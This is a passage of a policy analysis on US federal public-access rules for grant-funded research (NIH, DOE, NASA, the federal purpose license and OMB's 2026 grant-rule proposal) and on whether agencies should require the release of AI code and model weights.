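NIH's plan to require grantees to publish preprints of their findings is still only a proposal, and the agency will take public comments on the draft. Quinn (2026), in *NIH Plans to Require Grantees to Publish Preprints of Findings*, described it as a coming requirement. Marcum (2026), in *NIH Finally Gets Serious About Preprints*, expects that authors will have to post a preprint when they submit the paper to a journal, but NIH's statement gives no such deadline.

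Preprints are currently optional at NIH, and posting one does not satisfy the access policy. Marcum says this is because the statute behind the policy covers peer-reviewed manuscripts, and suggests that NIH accept preprints peer-reviewed outside a journal. Without such a change, authors would have to post a preprint and later deposit the accepted manuscript too.

The change would be small for most machine-learning researchers, who already routinely post preprints, usually on arXiv. The eligible servers include arXiv, bioRxiv, medRxiv and Research Square, according to *The NIH and Preprints* (telescoper, 2026). Medical AI groups might notice the change more. The plan goes beyond the 2022 memo, which left preprints out, but it concerns papers and would not by itself make code or weights public.

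### DOE and NASA

DOE's rule for papers resembles NIH's. Grantees submit the accepted manuscript to the department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, which makes it public. DOE reserves its license in the award, before the author signs anything with a publisher. It therefore holds that an author who later transfers copyright to a journal can still deposit the manuscript without infringing the copyright.

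DOE is stricter than NIH about data plans at the application stage. Most research proposals to DOE must include one, and DOE can reject a proposal that lacks a required plan before scientific review. DOE reviewers assess the plan with the rest of the proposal, whereas NIH normally keeps plans out of the scored criteria. If a grantee does not follow its plan, DOE can withhold or adjust funds at the end of a performance period, and the failure may count against later applications.

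DOE's wording on code goes further than NIH's. In a passage quoted by Gee and Shensky from its plan for carrying out Executive Order 14303, DOE lists "scientific software" among the products to which its public access plan provides access, along with articles, conference proceedings and research data. This shows that DOE regards software as part of public access, but the passage only describes a program and does not specify what grantees must release or when. A university with DOE funding would need to check its award terms and the call for proposals for any such requirement. The passage does not mention trained models.

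NASA's Science Mission Directorate, which funds research in fields such as astronomy and Earth science, has the strictest rule on code. Gee and Shensky report that every proposal must include a software management plan, and that researchers must make their software freely available when the associated paper is published. They must also give the software a persistent identifier, so a link to GitHub, the code-hosting site where most AI researchers keep their work, is not enough alone. The directorate exempts software that can't be released for legal, security or intellectual property reasons, and software developed for sale.

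A group that trains a model on satellite images with this money must therefore publish its training and testing scripts unless an exemption applies. Whether it must also publish the weights depends on what counts as software. Gee and Shensky's working definition of software is anything that "tells a computer to do something". A training script clearly fits that definition, but a file of weights may not, because it does nothing until another program loads it.

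## The arguments for and against requiring release

The 2022 memo leaves agencies to decide whether to require the release of most code and weights. The groups that lobby on public access have argued mainly about articles and datasets, sometimes about code, and very little about trained models. Some of their arguments apply to AI better than others.

### The taxpayer argument

In a December 2025 letter, SPARC (2025) urged OSTP to guarantee that anyone can read and reuse the results of taxpayer-funded research, immediately and for free. SPARC counts code among those results and wants agencies to require researchers to deposit the code behind a paper along with the manuscript and data. It discusses AI only as a use for research, arguing that companies and the government should be able to train models on federally funded papers, data and code. It does not ask for researchers to release their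 own models.

In 2020, before the Nelson memo, OSTP invited comments on public access to "Publications, Data and Code". Joseph (2020), in *SPARC Response to Federal Register Request for Information 85 FR 9488*, asked for free access to the data and tools "needed to validate their conclusions (software, code, etc.)" as soon as an article appeared. The Research Software Alliance's *Response to US RFI* (2020) focused on better recognition for research software, which might lead more people to share code voluntarily but isn't an argument for requiring it.

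Two years later, OSTP issued a memo that covered publications and data but not code. The administration had changed by then, so the omission is not conclusive, but it is further evidence that OSTP did not regard code as a kind of data. SPARC's *Fact Sheet* on the memo also lists only articles and data.

The taxpayer argument is strong for papers. The grant pays for the research, journals do not normally pay authors, and providing free copies costs very little. Joseph cites an NIH estimate that making all NIH-funded articles available through PubMed Central costs less than $5 million a year. The argument is also fairly strong for code, which students and staff on federal grants write as part of the research.

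The argument for release based on public funding is weaker for weights, because the public has often paid for only part of the model. If a cloud company donates the computing time for the bridge-crack model, the grant covers the students' wages and the photographs. The company covers most of the training bill and could fairly ask for a say in what happens to the model. If the company also supplied the base model, the existing model that the group trained further, then most of the finished file is the company's work.

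The argument for requiring release still holds, because many base models come with licenses that allow redistribution. If the license forbids it, a research group can often still release its own training code and data, so that anyone with lawful access to the base model can repeat the work. A funder could also require grantees to settle the terms of release before they accept a company's help. Some companies would then withdraw their offers, however, and many university groups cannot afford to train large models alone.

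The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities own and patent inventions they make with federal money, and charge companies to use them. Public funding alone is therefore not a sufficient reason for free release under US law. The taxpayer argument supports release as a default for grant-funded models, with exceptions for what outside partners contributed.

### The verification argument

Authors Alliance, which represents authors who want their work widely read, told NIH that public data make it easier for others to validate and replicate earlier research. The Association of American Universities, the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities, and the Council on Governmental Relations, which represents research institutions on federal rules, made a similar argument in their joint response to the 2020 request. They wrote that data sharing lets other researchers test whether a study is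 reliable and helps build public trust (AAU, APLU and COGR, 2020). OSTP had asked about code by name, but the three associations wrote almost nothing specific to it and did not discuss AI models.

The argument applies to code at least as well as to data, because Gundersen and colleagues could reproduce AI studies much more often when both had been shared. It applies to model weights mainly when a paper makes a claim about one particular model.

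Verification does not always require public release, however. An independent team can test a model under a confidentiality agreement, or query it through an online service without receiving the weights. The taxpayer argument supports access for everyone, but verification may take only a few competent checkers. An agency that cares mostly about reliable results could therefore require the university to give checkers access and let it keep the weights private.

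### The government's rights in grant-funded work

Supporters of open access also argue that the government already has the legal power it needs, relying mainly on the federal purpose license in 2 CFR 200.315(b). Under the eCFR's current text, a university can hold the copyright in work it develops with a grant, but the agency keeps an irrevocable right to use that work "for Federal purposes" without paying. Paragraph (d), which Authors Alliance's *LPOA—Appendix A* (2024) reprints, gives the government a separate right to data.

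| | Federal purpose license, 200.315(b) | Right to data, 200.315(d) |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Copyrighted work that the recipient developed or acquired under the award | Data produced under the award |
| The government may | Reproduce, publish or use the work for federal purposes, and authorize others to do so | Obtain, reproduce, publish or use the data, and authorize others to do so for federal purposes |
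| Power to require deposit in a public repository | Yes, in one the agency designates | Not stated, but the agency can obtain the data and publish them itself |
| Code | Covered | Covered only if code counts as data |
| Weights | Covered only if copyright protects them | Covered only if weights count as data |

Both paragraphs give rights to the government, but a grantee doesn't have to publish anything until an agency acts on them. For papers, agencies have designated repositories and written the deposit requirement into their award terms. An agency could do the same for code, which copyright clearly protects.

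The Department of Labor goes further by requiring grantees to openly license the intellectual property they produce under its discretionary awards, and the Department of Education has similar requirements, according to Authors Alliance's *Grant Accounting as Publishing Policy* (2026). On a plain reading, the Labor rule covers code. It shows that an agency can build on the government's right to use funded work and require grantees to share it.

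Weights are harder to fit into either paragraph. Copyright protects human authorship, and a computer sets the weights automatically, so it is unsettled whether copyright covers them. If it does not, paragraph (b) gives the government no rights in them. Paragraph (d) applies only if the weights count as data, which is doubtful for most models. A model's weights could therefore fall outside both provisions even if a grant paid for all its training.

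SPARC's proposed award clause would probably fill this gap, although the group's letter never mentions weights. The clause would let an agency make public "all data, code, or other intangible property" that the recipient produces with the award. It would not cover a base model that a company had already built with its own money.

### The publishers' objection and the replies

STM, the publishers' association, argues in *Public Access, Copyright, and Publications Reporting Federally Funded Research* that the license exists for internal government purposes and does not allow an agency to compete with private publishers. In STM's view, a government that wants to give something away should buy it through a procurement contract. STM adds that copyright owners could sue for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, which covers infringement by the government. Its argument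 concerns articles and does not address AI code or weights.

The library and author groups reply, as DOE does, that the license takes effect before an author transfers copyright to a journal. SPARC argues that it therefore takes precedence over the transfer. The *Statement in support of using the Federal purpose license* adds that individual authors have little power to negotiate with publishers, and that a license covering everyone would spare them from trying.

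The replies are more convincing on the text. Paragraph (b) expressly includes the right to require deposit in public access repositories, which is hard to reconcile with a license for internal use only. The threat of compensation adds little, because the statute provides compensation for infringement and a use within the license does not infringe. STM also says the memo seems to require free access to the final published version, but the accepted manuscript is enough.

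Its best point comes from *Stanford v. Roche*, a 2011 patent case in which the Supreme Court held that a university must secure rights from its staff before it can pass them on to the government. Universities commonly leave the copyright in articles to the professors who write them, so a university may be promising the government a license it has no power to grant. This is less of a problem for code, because universities more often claim ownership of software.

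Universities disagree about the license. In 2024, AAU, APLU, COGR and the Association of American Medical Colleges objected to NIH's plan to take a license modeled on it. They pointed out that Congress had given NIH a specific mandate in 2008 that allowed a delay of up to 12 months and required NIH to respect copyright law. They proposed a narrower license that would let NIH post the manuscript on the day of publication. The University of California's *UC Comments in Response to NIH's RFI* strongly supported NIH's wording, particularly because it allowed broad reuse and derivative works.

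The university groups disagreed more about what else people may do with the papers than about whether people should be able to read them. That matters to AI developers who want to train models on the literature, but neither set of comments covered the release of models that universities build.

### Cost and burden

The university associations mostly support public access but worry about who will pay for it. In its comments on NIH's plan for the 2022 memo, COGR (2023) supported the benefits of ending the embargo but wanted help with publication fees and with costs that arise after a grant closes, such as data storage. It also complained that a researcher might have to deposit the same paper in four places. The comments do not mention code or AI. The research libraries' association, ARL (2022), and allied groups strongly supported the memo, although speakers at their event on it also raised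 the cost of compliance.

Sharing data costs more than sharing papers. The leaders of the House Science Committee made this point to OSTP, according to ASME's *House Science Committee Questions Administration on Open Access Policies*. Two surveys have tried to estimate the cost of sharing data.

COGR's *Data Management and Sharing (DMS) and the Cost of Compliance* (2023) projected that NIH's data-sharing policy would cost a university with at least $100 million a year in federal research spending almost $1.4 million annually, or more than $165 million across 120 such universities. COGR based the projection on the opinions of 29 institutions, collected in the fall of 2022, before the policy took effect. The institutions rated the expected burden on each office from 1 to 4, and COGR converted the averages into dollars using its own scale, on which 2.5 counted as $0 and 4 as $225,000. Faculty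 time makes up $708,000 of the total for each university, and COGR concedes that this figure could be too high or too low.

Hofelich Mohr, Carlson and colleagues (2024), in *Making Research Data Publicly Accessible*, asked six research universities what they had spent on data management and sharing. The universities spent an average of $2.5 million a year each, ranging from about $800,000 to over $6 million. Researchers spent an average of $29,800 per project, or about 6% of the award. The share was highest for small grants, at about 15% in the bottom quarter by award size, compared with 1% in the top quarter.

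These figures are better than the projection, but only 91 researchers supplied them and the response rate was 8.4%. The figures also include the cost of storing and organizing data during a project, much of which a careful laboratory would pay anyway. Neither survey isolates the added cost of making data public.

There is even less evidence for AI. Hofelich Mohr and colleagues surveyed biomedical and environmental scientists, materials scientists, physicists and psychologists, but not computer scientists. Neither survey estimated the cost of releasing code or a model. Storing one set of weights can be inexpensive, since a model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 14 gigabytes. Staff time is likely to cost more. On the smallest grants in the survey, it took up about twice as much of the award as equipment and software did.

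For code, researchers would spend much of that time tidying files, writing instructions and answering strangers' questions. An agency could spare them most of this work by requiring only the code as it stood when the paper appeared, with no duty to maintain it. Even untidy code is worth having, because poor documentation made little difference to Gundersen and colleagues' results.

### Patents and commercial value

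Writing about articles, STM argues that a broad government license conflicts with the Bayh-Dole Act, which it says leaves the development of research to the private sector. *IP Scholars File Comments with OSTP on Public Access to Scholarly Publications* (2020), from C-IP2, a center at George Mason University, is also about articles and similarly argues that weakening owners' exclusive rights would harm the review and commercialization of research.

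Bayh-Dole is a poor reason to keep code secret. The act concerns inventions, which 2 CFR 200.315(c) leaves to separate patent rules, and the act also reserves a license for the government. A group can publish its code and still patent its method if it files in time. US law allows a year after the inventor's own publication, while many other countries require filing before publication. The paper usually discloses the method, so the university has to consider patents before the paper appears, whether or not it releases the code.

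The commercial objection is stronger for model weights. A university can keep a patent after publishing the research, but few customers will pay for access to a model that anyone can download. One compromise is to release the weights under a license that allows research but not commercial use. Other scientists could then check the findings, and the university could still sell commercial rights. This would not satisfy SPARC, which wants companies and entrepreneurs to be able to reuse publicly funded work.

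### Privacy, export controls and misuse

AAU, APLU and COGR told OSTP in 2020 that any access policy had to fit with privacy rules for research participants and with export controls, the laws that restrict sending sensitive technology abroad. They asked agencies for clear guidance on how to balance openness and security. They commented on research outputs in general and did not mention the misuse of AI models.

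Misuse is one of the better arguments against requiring the release of all model weights. A university can correct a paper or take down a dataset, but it can't recall a model from people who have already copied it and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Most grant-funded models, such as one that finds cracks in bridges, pose little danger of this kind, but a model that helps design pathogens poses much more.

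Supporters of required release usually reply that the memo, NSF and NIH already allow exceptions. Researchers can also share sensitive material under controlled access, which means giving it only to approved users or letting them work with it on a secure system.

This is a good answer for datasets such as the hospital notes, but a less complete one for weights. NSF expects the request for an exception in the proposal, when the team may not yet know what its model will be able to do. Controlled access also has weaknesses, since an approved user can leak a downloaded model, and running the model on a secure server costs money for as long as the service lasts. A workable release rule for weights would need to let a team request an exception after it has trained and tested the model.

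### Who pays to publish

The most immediate dispute is about the fees for publishing papers. Many open access journals charge authors a fee, called an article processing charge, which grants have often covered. Agencies' access policies do not require anyone to pay it, because depositing the accepted manuscript is free. However, SPARC reports that a growing number of publishers tell authors they must pay to keep the right to deposit. SPARC wants agencies to stop funding these charges. *The NIH 2025 Public Access Policy* (Ryus, King and Melnick, 2026) warns that unless someone deals with the charges, immediate access could make it harder for some researchers to afford to publish.

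On 29 May 2026, OMB proposed to disallow publication charges as part of its rewrite of the Uniform Guidance. According to Authors Alliance, grants could cover them only if a federal law required it or the agency approved them case by case. It is unclear whether agencies could give this approval in the grant budget or would have to give it separately for each paper. Requiring approval for each paper would amount to a near ban. The proposal would also disallow journal subscriptions, though perhaps not those of university libraries. It leaves the federal purpose license unchanged.

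The rewrite would affect much more than publishing. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) explains that agencies could end a grant whenever they decided it was in their interest. The agencies that joined the proposal have until now adopted the guidance through their own regulations, but later OMB changes would apply to them automatically.

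NSF's draft grant guidance of June 2026 followed OMB's proposal and disallowed publication costs. FASEB objected that this contradicted NSF's requirement of immediate public access. In its revision of 28 October, NSF dropped the ban and the language aligning its guidance with OMB's proposal. Researchers could again request money for journal costs and page charges, except for the cost of "prior or early publication". NSF intends to wait for final government-wide rules before making related changes.

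Congress had already blocked the rule temporarily. *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (Nonprofit Brief, 2026) reports that President Trump signed a stopgap spending law on 2 September. Section 157 of that law bars OMB from issuing the rule or a substantially similar one, but the bar expires on 11 December, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (American Institute of Biological Sciences, 2026). The bar may also be too narrow. *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026) reports that more than 100 organizations complained to Congress in November that other agencies, including NASA and DOE, were trying to put parts of the proposal into their own policies.

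No extension was in place by 7 December. Cohen (2026) reported in *BGOV Budget* that negotiators had not agreed on a new funding bill, and *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science* found no language blocking the rule in any of the proposed bills. If the bar lapses, OMB can finalize the rule, although Knott expects a legal challenge.

The effect on AI research would be uneven. A team publishing a hospital model in a medical journal could lose grant money for the journal's fee, while a group that publishes in free conference proceedings might barely be affected.
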